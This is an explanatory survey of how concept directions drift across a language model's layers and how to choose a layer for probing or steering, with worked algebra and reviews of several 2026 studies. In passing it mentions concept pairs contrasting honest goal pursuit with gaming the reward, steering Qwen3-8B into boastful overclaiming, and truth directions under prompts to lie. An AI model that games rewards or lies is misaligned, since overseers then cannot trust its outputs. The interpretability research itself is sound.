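# How concept directions change across the layers of a language model, and how to choose a layer to probe or steer

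## What a concept direction is and why it can change with depth

A concept direction is a direction in a language model's internal activity that separates text with some property, such as truth or positive sentiment, from text without it. Researchers measure how far a model's activity lies along the direction to detect the concept, and push the activity along it to change what the model writes. Both uses require choosing a layer, because a model has dozens of layers, each with its own activity, and the direction found at one layer is often a poor match for the one found ten layers later. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a survey of 17 concepts in 29 models, compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the band of layers where it forms. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.285, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

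A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and at the end converts the result into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Llama-3.1-8B, a model that appears often in this literature, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The usual picture of what happens in between comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Write h(l) for the vector at layer l:

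h(l+1) = h(l) + block(h(l))

A block has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions (the formula omits these), and then a small neural network called the MLP processes the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer is the original token vector plus everything the blocks so far have added.

Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 14 of 32 and layer 21 of 48 both have a relative depth of about 0.44.

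### Estimating a direction at one layer

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Run the model on examples with the concept and on examples without it, record h(l) for each, average the two groups and subtract:

Δ(l) = mean of h(l) with the concept − mean of h(l) without it

Some papers call this the mass-mean direction. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed it for 1,036 concepts, each paired with an opposite, such as pursuing a goal honestly and gaming the reward. A language model wrote 1,000 stories for each side. Pairing the same concept with a different opposite gives a different direction, because the opposite is part of the definition. The choice of tokens can also change the direction. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over most of each story, while other groups used only the last token or the full stop that ends a sentence.

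Two directions can be compared by their cosine, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose one unit vector is fixed and a second is drawn at random in d dimensions. The second vector's squared entries sum to 1 and all have the same average, so its squared component along the first vector averages 1/d. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 is about nineteen times that, even though its angle of 73 degrees would look close to perpendicular in a flat drawing.

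The 1/√d rule assumes that activity spreads evenly over all the dimensions, but in real models it does not. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small 12-layer models with 768 dimensions and found that the effective number of dimensions fell to roughly ten in the middle of the network. Two random vectors drawn from such concentrated activity would have a typical cosine closer to 0.3 than to the 0.04 expected for 768 dimensions. Oskin also warns against reading meaning into angles near 90 degrees, since they arise by chance in high-dimensional spaces.

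The difference of means ignores how widely the examples scatter within each group. A trained probe takes the scatter into account. It is a classifier, usually a linear one such as logistic regression, that learns one weight for each number in h(l) so that the weighted sum separates the labelled examples. An older formula, the Fisher discriminant, shows what happens to the scatter:

w = Σ⁻¹ Δ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how the entries of h(l) vary together among examples of the same class. Suppose Δ is (1,0), both coordinates have variance 1 within each class, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula then gives (1, −0.8), up to scale, which is 39 degrees away from the difference of means. The second coordinate doesn't distinguish the classes by itself, but subtracting some of it from the first cancels noise that the two share.

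Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. If the classes in this example are bell-shaped, the difference of means gives an AUROC of 0.76 and the Fisher direction gives 0.88. Two sound methods can therefore find different directions in the same data at the same layer, here with a cosine of 0.78, so a comparison between layers has to use the same method at every layer.

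Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that logistic probes and the Fisher formula give the same direction when both classes are bell-shaped with the same covariance. Experiments often have fewer examples than dimensions, so Σ has no inverse and practitioners add a small constant to its diagonal. In that case, a logistic probe with little or no penalty on its weights tends towards the separator with the widest margin instead of the Fisher direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, consider the tilt a fault when the goal is to find the concept's own direction. In their experiments on true and false statements, the difference of means classified about as well as logistic regression but had more influence on the model's answers.

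Steering uses that influence by adding a multiple of a vector v to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model runs, replacing h(l) with h(l) + αv. When Scherbakov and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to argue that it was better than similar systems, and steered layer 25 towards overclaiming, the model wrote "My vast knowledge and exceptional intellect are second to none." The added vector was large, at half the length of a typical vector in the stream.

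The logit lens needs no labelled examples. It applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate layer, as if the remaining blocks added nothing, and shows which words score highest. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found it unreliable in several models. The paper attributed this partly to "representational drift", meaning that a middle layer may represent a feature differently from the last layer, which is the only one the output matrix fits.

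### How a block turns the direction

Drift follows from the residual update with one line of algebra. The update holds for every example, so it holds for averages. Average it over the examples with the concept, average it over the examples without, and subtract:

Δ(l+1) = Δ(l) + δ(l)

The term δ(l) is the average vector that block l adds on examples with the concept minus the average vector it adds on the others. The equation is exact even though the block is nonlinear, because it averages only the vectors the block adds. The direction stays fixed only if δ(l) is zero or lies along Δ(l) without cancelling it, and nothing in the architecture guarantees this.

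Two dimensions are enough to show how a concept direction can change with depth. Suppose the difference of means at some layer is (1,0), and a probe measures the first coordinate.

If the next block adds (0,1) to the difference between the class means, the difference changes from (1,0) to (1,1). This turns the direction by 45 degrees, so its cosine with the old one is 0.71. The class means still differ by 1 on the first coordinate, so the old probe separates them as well as before. Its AUROC also stays the same unless the block changes the scatter along that coordinate, but the probe doesn't use the new evidence on the second coordinate.

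If the block adds (−2,0) instead, the difference becomes (−1,0), which is a reversal. The old probe now ranks the classes backwards, and if the scatter is unchanged, an AUROC of 0.9 becomes 0.1. If the block adds (−1,1), the difference becomes (0,1). Its cosine with the old direction is 0, so the old probe gives both class means the same score.

Let a be the part of δ(l) along the current direction and b the part at right angles to it, both as fractions of the current direction's length. The cosine between the old and new directions is (1+a)/√((1+a)² + b²). A block can turn the direction by any angle less than 90 degrees without removing any of the current direction. To turn it by more than 90 degrees, the block has to add a component that points opposite to the current direction and is longer than it.

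Elhage and colleagues noted that information in the residual stream persists until a later layer deletes it by writing its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites a measurement in a four-layer model where later components removed about ninety percent of one attention head's output.

The best evidence for concept directions comes from Scherbakov and colleagues, who split each difference of means into the token-vector difference plus the write of every attention and MLP part. The sum reproduced the measured direction to within 1%. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 blocks, the typical MLP write opposed the current concept direction from block 8 to block 21 and supported it from block 22 on. Each step was small, with the MLP at block 10 removing about a tenth of the direction's length, but the steps added up. By layer 18 the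 accumulated attention writes and the accumulated MLP writes pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.7, and a probe reads what remains after they partly cancel. This remainder can turn quickly, because a modest change in either sum is large compared with it. The same subtraction also affected the situation that both stories in a pair share, so it is not specific to the concept.

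Reversals also occur in practice. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that the truth directions under honest prompts and under prompts to lie start out parallel and end up nearly opposite. Δ may turn because the concept itself has changed, or because the blocks are turning the whole space and every concept with it. A layer map, which is a function fitted to predict one layer's activations from another's, helps to tell these cases apart.

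### Three questions inside "which layer?"

The layer that "holds" a concept can mean the layer where an observer can read it, where changing it changes the model's behaviour, or where the model computes it. Suppose block 8 alone computes a concept and writes it into the residual stream, blocks 12 to 15 act on it, and no later block erases it. A probe then succeeds at every layer from 9 upwards, but steering works only up to layer 15.

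A layer sweep tests how well a concept can be read from each layer by fitting a probe there and scoring it on examples it has not seen. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested this with sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving although Mary is the nearer noun. When asked, a small Qwen3 model chose the right name 25% of the time, while a linear probe on its activations reached 90%. The probe's score is somewhat inflated because it is the best over many layers and token combinations on a few dozen sentences, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

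Testing which layers affect behaviour requires intervening on the model. One can steer at each layer in turn and score the output, or use activation patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, saved the residual stream at one position and layer, and copied it into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. Where this moved the answer from "false" towards "true", the copied activity affected the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that what one learns depends on the direction of copying. Copying from a run that works into one that fails finds activity sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way finds activity the behaviour needs.

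The layers where a concept can be read may be far from the layers where it can be steered, and either can come first. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered models to perform simple tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens recovered the answer only at layers 28 to 32. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found the opposite order in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. On sequences such as days of the week, a small nonlinear probe recovered the next item at layer 5 with 91% accuracy, but steering had no effect at layer 13 and worked at layer 24. The results probably differ because the vectors encoded different information. Nadaf's vectors separated prompts with worked examples of a task from prompts without them, so they encoded an instruction that later blocks still had to carry out, whereas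 Billa's vectors separated prompts by their answer.

Neither kind of sweep can show where the model computes the concept. A patch to the residual stream at layer 15 carries everything the earlier blocks wrote, so it can't show which of them computed the concept. Finding the source requires removing the outputs of individual components and checking whether the concept's signal falls. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They traced which internal features fed a toxicity probe at layer 22 and which fed the model's prediction of the next word. Removing the features that fed only the probe cut its average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next word. Removing those that fed only the next-word prediction changed the word every time and left the probe's average score at 102. The separation was weaker for truthfulness,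 where the probe score fell by less than a third and the next word changed in a quarter of cases.

Even two causal tests can identify different layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used patching to find which layers of GPT-J, an older model, carry a given fact, then edited the weights at various layers to overwrite it. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and the patching results explained 1.6%. Different methods do sometimes identify nearby layers. In the Qwen3-8B measurements of Scherbakov and colleagues, the MLP writes began to build the final concept direction at block 19, steering expressed the concept most strongly at layer 19, and a probe on single tokens worked best at layer 23.

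## Measuring how far a direction turns between layers

Measuring drift requires estimating the concept direction separately at every layer, with the same examples, token position and method. A change in any of these would look like drift. Two sound methods, for example, can give different directions even at the same layer. Common software returns 33 vectors per token for a 32-layer model, starting with the token's vector before the first block, so a comparison that overlooks this extra vector is off by one at every layer.

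The next step is to compute the cosine between the directions at every pair of layers. Cosines between neighbouring layers show where the direction turns, and cosines between distant layers show how far it has turned overall. Both are needed because small turns can add up to a large one or cancel out.

A cosine of 0.8 between the directions estimated at two layers could mean that the direction turned by 37 degrees, or that it didn't change and the estimates were noisy. Telling these apart requires two reference values, the cosine expected for an unchanged direction and the cosine expected for unrelated directions.

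### The noise floor

Even when a direction hasn't changed between two layers, the cosine between its estimates will be below 1, because each estimate comes from a limited sample. One can measure how far below by splitting the examples at random into two halves, estimating the direction from each half at the same layer, and taking the cosine between the two estimates. This cosine is called the noise floor, a slightly misleading name because it is roughly the highest cosine one can expect between two layers when the direction hasn't changed. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the "reliability ceiling" and compares the cosine between two directions with it instead of with 1.

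A short calculation shows what sets the floor. Suppose activations scatter around their class mean with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, and the true class means are a distance δ apart. With m examples per class, the estimated difference of means misses the true one by a random vector whose squared length averages 2dσ²/m. In high dimensions this error is almost at right angles to the true difference and to the error in any other sample. The cosine between two independent estimates is therefore about

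δ² / (δ² + 2dσ²/m)

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) gives the floor as 1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ. The two expressions agree when each half holds n/2 examples per class. The formula matched the measured floors to within 0.0008 at every depth. In 4,096 dimensions, with class means 20σ apart, the floor is 0.86 with 250 examples per class and 0.96 with 1,000.

With enough data, the floor can be so high that even a cosine near 1 proves little. The same paper applies its formula to a published cosine of 0.996 between directions before and after quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. Under one set of assumptions, the floor was at least 0.996 for samples of 512 or more, so the published cosine was no evidence that quantization had preserved the direction.

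Models differ widely in how many examples they need. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, James Henry measured the floor with 250 pairs of passages per concept. It was between 0.966 and 0.975 for seven models, but only 0.760 for Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2 models spread each concept's contrast over many more dimensions than the others, which makes an average harder to estimate accurately. A curve fitted to Gemma-2-2B's results implies that a typical concept would need about 930 pairs for a floor of 0.95.

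The floor also allows a correction for noise. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text changes models' answers, gives two standard formulas for correlations that also apply to cosines. If the directions from two halves of the data have cosine r, directions from two full-size samples would have cosine 2r/(1 + r), which is the full-size floor. The observed cosine between two layers' directions is the true cosine multiplied by √(f₁f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the layers' full-size floors. With floors of 0.5 and 0.98, an observed cosine of 0.28 gives an estimated true cosine of 0.40.

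This correction assumes that the errors at the two layers are independent, but they usually aren't, because both estimates come from the same texts and an odd example shifts the averages at both layers in related ways. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 between concept vectors at neighbouring layers, but an agreement of only about 0.70 between two halves of the data in the middle layers. At the full sample size, that agreement would rise only to 0.82, so independent errors would keep the cosine between layers below about 0.82. The measured cosines are higher, which suggests that shared errors account for part of the similarity between layers.

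This can be fixed by estimating the direction at one layer from half of the examples and at the other layer from the other half, then dividing the cosine between the two estimates by √(f₁f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are now the split-half floors.

### Random directions and the sign

Random unit vectors are the usual reference for unrelated directions, but their cosines are too close to zero for a fair comparison when a model's activity is concentrated in a few dimensions. Shuffled labels give a better reference. This method assigns the labels "concept" and "no concept" to the examples at random, recomputes the difference of means at one layer, and takes its cosine with the real direction at the other. The shuffled direction comes from real activations, so it has the same uneven spread. Repeating this many times gives the range of cosines expected by chance.

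The cosine should keep its sign, because without it a complete reversal looks the same as no drift. Henry takes absolute values on the grounds that the sign of a difference of means depends only on which class is labeled positive. That is true of a single direction, but swapping the labels flips the direction at both layers and leaves the cosine between them unchanged, so the choice of labels can't explain a negative cosine.

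### How small turns add up

Let c be the cosine between a concept's directions at any two adjacent layers. The new unit direction is c times the old one plus √(1 − c²) times a unit vector perpendicular to the old one. If that perpendicular vector is random, it is also nearly perpendicular to the direction at the starting layer, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are. Only the first term then contributes much to the cosine with the starting direction, so each layer multiplies that cosine by about c, and after k layers it is about c^k.

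| Cosine per layer | Angle per layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

A cosine of 0.9 between neighbours looks like stability, yet ten such steps bring it down to 0.35.

This result assumes that the turns are independent. If every 26-degree turn went the same way in the same plane, the direction would be at right angles to its start between the third and fourth layers and almost exactly opposite after seven. If later turns undid earlier ones, it would end up near where it began. With independent turns, the cosine c^k shrinks towards 0 without crossing it, so a clearly negative cosine between two layers is a sign of systematic turning.

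Noise lowers the cosine by the same factor however far apart the layers are. If a direction never moves and the noise floor is 0.9, the cosine is 0.9 both between neighbouring layers and between layers ten apart. Raising the cosine between neighbours to the tenth power would give 0.35 and make it look as if the direction had drifted a lot. A better model of the cosine between layers k apart is f × c^k, where f is the noise floor and c is the cosine between neighbouring layers without noise. Cosines measured at several distances can separate f from c, because only c^k changes with distance.

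Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reasoning in *Spectral Principal Paths* to argue that concept directions stay fairly stable. They assumed a turn of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) at each of 32 layers. If all the turns went the same way, they would add up to about 182 degrees. If they were independent, like the steps of a random walk, the total would be 5.7 times the square root of 32, or about 32 degrees. The compounding formula also gives about 32 degrees, since the cosine of 5.7 degrees is 0.995, and 0.995³² is 0.85, the cosine of about 32 degrees.

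Tian and colleagues measured turns five to seven times as large as the one assumed here. In their four models, the average cosine between neighbouring layers ranged from 0.785 to 0.881, or 28 to 38 degrees per layer. At Llama-3.1-8B's average of 0.847, independent turns would leave a cosine of about 0.005 after 32 layers, which is almost a right angle. The 32 degrees is therefore an illustration of the formula, not an estimate for these models.

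Some of the measured turning may come from the estimator. Tian and colleagues took 80 pairs of inputs per concept and subtracted the activations within each pair. Instead of averaging these differences, which would give the difference of means, they used the leading singular vector of the matrix of differences, the single direction that best accounts for them. Their theorem limits how far this direction can turn in one layer, but the limit is only useful if the leading singular value is much larger than the second. In the experiments it was only 1.6 to 1.8 times as large on average, so a modest change in the data can turn the leading direction towards the second singular vector.

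An experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. When Tian and colleagues put nearly the same long opening before every input, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and the cosine between directions at neighbouring layers dropped by 0.06 to 0.09. A singular vector has no natural sign, so they report absolute cosines, which cannot show whether a direction reverses between layers. One could fix the sign at each layer by making the vector point from the average activation without the concept to the average with it.

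### Turning while a concept forms

*Geometric Evolution Maps* is the broadest survey of drift so far. Its second version, from August 2026, covers models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. At each layer, Henry computes the difference of means at the last token of each passage and a separation score, which is the distance between the class means divided by the spread within the classes. This score can rise and fall several times across the layers. Henry divides the model at the low points between peaks, then compares the direction at the start of each stretch of layers with the direction at its end. A concept has 2.2 stretches per model on average, and together they cover every layer.

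The average cosine was 0.285. Of the 493 combinations of concept and model, 91.5% had a cosine below 0.5 and 15.4% had one below 0.1. The model averages ranged from 0.10 in GPT-2 to 0.49 in Qwen2.5-3B, with no clear trend by size.

Directions turn unevenly across layers. On average, the sharpest step between neighbouring layers had a cosine of about 0.62, or an angle of 52 degrees. If a stretch of twelve layers includes one step that sharp, the other ten steps must have an average cosine of about 0.93 for the product to be 0.285. Much of the drift can therefore happen at one layer, and a table of cosines between neighbouring layers will show where.

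Noise is unlikely to explain the result, although the comparison with the floor is weaker evidence than it seems. Henry compares the cosine of 0.285 with a floor of 0.970, but measured that floor at the separation peak, where the signal is strongest, and not at the layers where the stretches begin, where the concept is faint and the estimates are noisier. For noise alone to produce a cosine of 0.285 when the direction had not changed, the floor at the start would have to be about 0.08, meaning that two halves of the data barely agreed. If the floor there were 0.5, the true cosine would be about 0.41, which is still a large turn.

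The mean cosine also depends on where one stretch of layers ends and the next begins. A direction has less room to turn in a short stretch, and the correlation between a stretch's length and its cosine was −0.53. Averaging over all stretches, instead of first averaging within each combination of concept and model, raises the mean from 0.285 to 0.342. Since Henry discarded the signs of the cosines, some of the higher values could be reversals.

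### The layer after the turning

Henry expected a direction to be most useful once it had stopped turning. To test this, Henry took the direction from the end of each stretch and used it at the next layer, which the paper calls the handoff layer. Henry compared this with the separation peak, where many researchers place their probes.

Henry describes the direction from the handoff layer as the more precise probe, but the main test measures the effect of removing the direction, not a classifier's accuracy. Henry subtracted each activation's component along the direction at one layer per stretch, then measured how much of the separation between the classes remained at the model's final layer. Removal at the handoff layers left less separation than removal at the peaks in 341 of 493 cases, or 69%. Removing the direction cut the separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction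 cut it by 0.07%.

But the handoff layer is never shallower than the peak, and removing a concept later has a built-in advantage in this test because fewer blocks remain to rebuild it before the final layer. Henry therefore compared each handoff layer with another layer at nearly the same depth. Removal at the handoff layer did better in only 263 of 493 cases (53%), no better than chance. Leaving out four models with known measurement problems raises the rate to 61%, but Henry tried eight combinations of models and statistical tests, and the advantage was significant in just one.

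In this control, the closest available layer is usually right next to the handoff layer, where the direction is likely to be similar. The result shows that the exact layer doesn't matter much, but it only weakly tests whether being several layers past the turning helps. Henry's choice of layer was also unstable, since two halves of the same data led to the same handoff layer only 55% of the time.

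Henry also found no accuracy advantage in probing at the handoff layer rather than at the peak. On held-out examples in six models, the average AUROC of difference-of-means probes at the two layers differed by only 0.0055, and the confidence interval included zero. The effect of removing a direction is also a poor guide in some models. In GPT-2, removing the direction at the handoff layers increased the separation for 12 of 17 concepts, and Henry has no explanation for this.

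Version 1 of the paper, from May 2026, made several stronger claims that Henry has since withdrawn. The most important was that removing the direction at the handoff layer reduced separation by 32.5 percentage points more than removing it at a layer of matched depth. However, the control intervention removed the direction at only one layer, while the handoff intervention removed it at 2.57 layers on average and reached much deeper into the model. The advantage disappeared when both used the same number of layers at similar depths.

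Version 1 also stated that a direction stays stable through the rest of the model once it has settled, but Henry had measured only the next step. Where that step can be measured, the cosine averages 0.828, and only about half of the values exceed 0.85. The method also never detected where turning ends. Version 1 described a threshold on the turn per layer, but the code had no such rule and placed the boundaries using only the separation score.

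Henry also withdrew claims that a model's size or type of attention determines whether the handoff layer works, and that the method beats probes based on principal components, which version 1 had not tested. The average cosine also rose from 0.233 to 0.285 after Henry applied one averaging rule throughout.

### Drift at fixed distances

Measuring at fixed distances avoids having to decide where to divide the layers. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using steering vectors for risk-taking in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built the vectors in nine ways, some from instructions such as "Take maximum risks", some from the model's own decisions in a card game, and others from personality descriptions. They then compared each vector with its own version at other middle layers.

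The absolute cosine was about 0.5 for directions two layers apart and close to the random level for directions eight layers apart. This is roughly what we would expect if the cosines multiplied from layer to layer, since a cosine of 0.5 over two layers corresponds to 0.71 per layer, and 0.71 to the eighth power is 0.06.

The exception was a vector called RISK-PERSONA, which kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even across 14 to 16 layers. Kocielnik and colleagues don't say why. One difference is that they averaged this vector over the model's own responses in a bold or cautious persona, whereas their standard recipe reads only the last token of the prompt. Averaging over many tokens may keep what is constant across a response and lose what is specific to the next word, which would make the vector change less across layers. Nobody has tested this explanation here.

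Drift also makes it harder to tell whether two concepts share a direction. Suppose the vectors for risk-taking and thrill-seeking are identical at every layer, and both turn by 90 degrees between layers 12 and 20. Comparing the first at layer 12 with the second at layer 20 gives a cosine of 0, which wrongly suggests that the concepts are unrelated. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compare two vectors only within the same layer, then average the cosines over layers. Turning both vectors together doesn't change the angle between them.

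Reversing these steps, by averaging each vector over the layers and then taking one cosine between the averages, changed the results by a factor of about eight. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to averaging over nearly perpendicular vectors, but that can't be the whole explanation. If vectors from different layers were all exactly perpendicular, the cosine between the two averages would equal the average of the within-layer cosines.

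Something else has to contribute. The two vectors may point in similar directions at some layers and in opposite directions at others. Opposite signs cancel in an average of vectors, but not in the average of absolute cosines that Kocielnik and colleagues report. Signed cosines for each layer would show whether this happened.

When two vectors come from the same layer, the depth of that layer has little effect on the cosine between them. The types of the two vectors explained 60% of the variation in cosine, and relative depth explained another 4.5%. Each vector turned quickly across layers, but its angles to the others changed much less, as one would expect if all concepts share part of the drift.

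Yang and colleagues measure how far two versions of one direction move apart across layers, for instance under honest prompts and prompts to lie. They compute the cosine between the two versions within each layer, and their score is the largest drop from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. The score is 2 if the versions start out identical and end up opposite. Choosing the largest of many drops gives a positive score even for noise, so they shuffle the labels 10,000 times and recompute the score each time to see what chance would produce.

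Other researchers compare vectors across layers directly. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) argues that this is valid because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so all directions lie in one space. In Gemma-3 12B, three of its vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, despite coming from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. High cosines across such a distance show that some directions turn far more slowly than the risk-taking vectors. A low cosine would be ambiguous, because the vectors might encode different things or the direction might have turned between layers.

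### Why studies report different amounts of drift

| Source | Estimate of the direction | Layers compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* | Centred concept vector | Neighbours | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Tian and colleagues | Leading singular vector of paired differences | Neighbours | 0.785 to 0.881 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Mostly differences of means at the last prompt token | Two apart | About 0.5 |
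| Kocielnik and colleagues | Same | Eight apart | Near random |
| *Geometric Evolution Maps* | Difference of means at the last token of a passage | Start and end of a stretch | 0.285 |

Much of the spread in these cosines comes from the distance between the layers compared. A cosine of 0.89 between neighbouring layers compounds to 0.28 over eleven layers, so the results of 0.89 and 0.285 could describe the same rate of turning.

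The risk-taking vectors do seem to turn faster. At 0.89 per layer, the cosine after two layers would be 0.79 instead of 0.5. The difference remains within a single model, since Tian and colleagues and Kocielnik and colleagues both used the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Tian and colleagues' average of 0.847 per layer implies a cosine of about 0.72 after two layers. The studies used different concepts, texts and ranges of layers, so we can't attribute the gap to any one of these. Noise may also contribute, because a low floor reduces the cosine at every distance.

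The estimator alone can create drift, because trained probes and the Fisher discriminant also respond to changes in the scatter around the class means. If the difference of means is (1,0) at two layers but the correlation between the coordinates rises from 0 to 0.8, the Fisher direction turns by 39 degrees while the difference of means does not change.

A fair comparison between studies therefore needs cosines between layers the same distance apart, computed with the same kind of token and estimator, and a noise floor for each layer. Published summaries rarely allow this. If a study only summarizes a stretch of layers, the sharpest single step is safer to compare than the cosine between the start and end. In Henry's data, the correlation between the sharpest step and the length of the stretch was only −0.07.

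## Telling a change of coordinates from a change in the concept

The cosine between a concept's directions at two layers can be low for two reasons. The blocks in between may have changed the coordinates of the whole space, so that every direction moved together and the information stayed the same. Or they may have changed how this concept relates to the others. The cosine can't distinguish these cases because it involves only one concept.

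Suppose truth lies along (1,0) at an early layer and positive sentiment along (0.8,0.6), so their cosine is 0.8. If the blocks rotate the whole plane clockwise by 90 degrees, truth moves to (0,−1) and sentiment to (0.6,−0.8). Each now has a cosine of 0 with its original direction, but the cosine between them is still 0.8. If only truth rotates, its cosine with its original direction is also 0, but its cosine with sentiment falls from 0.8 to −0.6.

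The whole space can rotate from layer to layer, even though the residual stream carries each vector forward unchanged, because each block adds to that vector. To apply a rotation R, a block has to add (R − I)h, where h is the block's input and I is the identity matrix. This is a fixed linear function of h, and according to *Through the Looking Glass*, about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear map of the vector it received.

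The task doesn't tie a concept to any particular direction either. Oskin compared small models trained in the same way from different random seeds. Even after the models were aligned by their outputs, their directions for the same concept were about 90 degrees apart at every layer, no closer than chance. The angles between concepts within one model are less arbitrary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that if blocks read the stream linearly, one could stretch or shear its coordinates, which changes the angles, and adjust the weights to compensate. But most language models rescale each vector to a standard length before a block reads it, and only rotations and reflections preserve length. These also preserve angles, so the tests below rely on angles between concepts.

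### Three tests

One test measures how fast vectors that represent no concept drift across layers. Such a vector, called a pseudo-concept, is the average activation over randomly chosen texts minus the average over all texts. If pseudo-concepts drift as fast as real concepts, we can't infer anything about the real concepts from their rate of drift.

Another test is to compute the cosine between every pair of concept directions at one layer, do the same at another layer, and correlate the two tables. If the directions have only rotated together, every cosine is unchanged and the correlation is 1. But a high correlation across all pairs can hide a change in one concept. Among 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, and each concept appears in only 99 of them, so one concept's relations to the others could change completely while the correlation stayed high. To study a single concept, one should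 correlate only its row in the two tables.

The most direct test fits a layer map, the linear map that best carries the directions of some concepts at layer l to their directions at layer m, and uses it to predict the directions of other concepts at layer m. The improvement over assuming no change measures how much of the drift is shared across concepts. The map must be tested on concepts that weren't used to fit it, because an unrestricted linear map in 4,096 dimensions can fit 100 independent directions perfectly, however they changed. Restricting the map to rotations and reflections also helps, because such a map fits well only if the angles between concept directions stay nearly the same.

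### Most drift in mathematical concepts is shared

Silvère Gangloff ran all three tests in an appendix of *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, which studies concepts such as groups, metric spaces and induction in four models with up to 32 billion parameters. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts per concept. For each concept, Gangloff averaged the activations at the last token of each text and subtracted the average over all concepts. Each of the 20 pseudo-concepts came from 90 texts drawn at random from the whole pool.

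A concept's vectors at neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity decayed with distance over about 10 to 11 layers. The values were the same for the pseudo-concepts. Gangloff concludes that the drift is a property of the residual stream, not of the concepts.

Noise in the concept vectors doesn't explain why their cosine between layers matches that of the pseudo-concepts. The concept vectors' noise floor of about 0.82 at the full sample size implies that noise makes up about 18% of a vector's squared length. The cosine between layers is then roughly a weighted average of the signal's cosine, with 82% of the weight, and the noise's cosine, with 18%. If the noise drifts like the pseudo-concepts, with a cosine of 0.89, and the whole vector also has a cosine of 0.89, the signal's cosine must be 0.89 too.

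The similarities between concepts suggest that the vectors turn together, since the tables of these similarities at different layers had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. Equal rates of drift alone don't prove this, because each vector could turn by 27 degrees in a different direction. Gangloff then fitted a map between layers on 75% of the concepts and tested it on the rest. The map could only rotate or reflect vectors within the space the concepts span.

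| Distance between layers | Cosine without the map | Cosine with the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| 4 layers | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.79 to 0.91 |

The ranges cover the four models. At both distances, the map removes roughly half of the gap between the cosine and 1. Raising the one-layer cosines after mapping, 0.94 and 0.98, to the fourth power gives 0.78 and 0.92, almost exactly the range measured at four layers, so the changes that the map misses also accumulate from layer to layer. Some of them may be real changes in individual concepts. Others may come from the fit, because the map is well determined only for directions in the span of the concepts used to fit it, and a held-out concept's direction can lie partly outside that span.

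The relations between concepts hardly changed, although the map left a held-out cosine as low as 0.79. Both can happen if each concept turns with the others and also gains a component of its own, at right angles to everything else. These components would lower the held-out cosine and shrink all the cosines between concepts by the same factor, which would not affect the correlation between the tables.

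Gangloff cautions that the sampling noise shared between layers can inflate both the correlation between the tables and the success of the map.

In the study's main results, simple word statistics predicted how closely two concepts are related at least as well as the concept vectors did. After Gangloff removed the part that word statistics explained, nothing of this relation remained in the vectors. Relations may therefore be stable across layers partly because the texts share vocabulary, which doesn't change with depth. A concept could gain a new role in the model's reasoning without this test detecting it.

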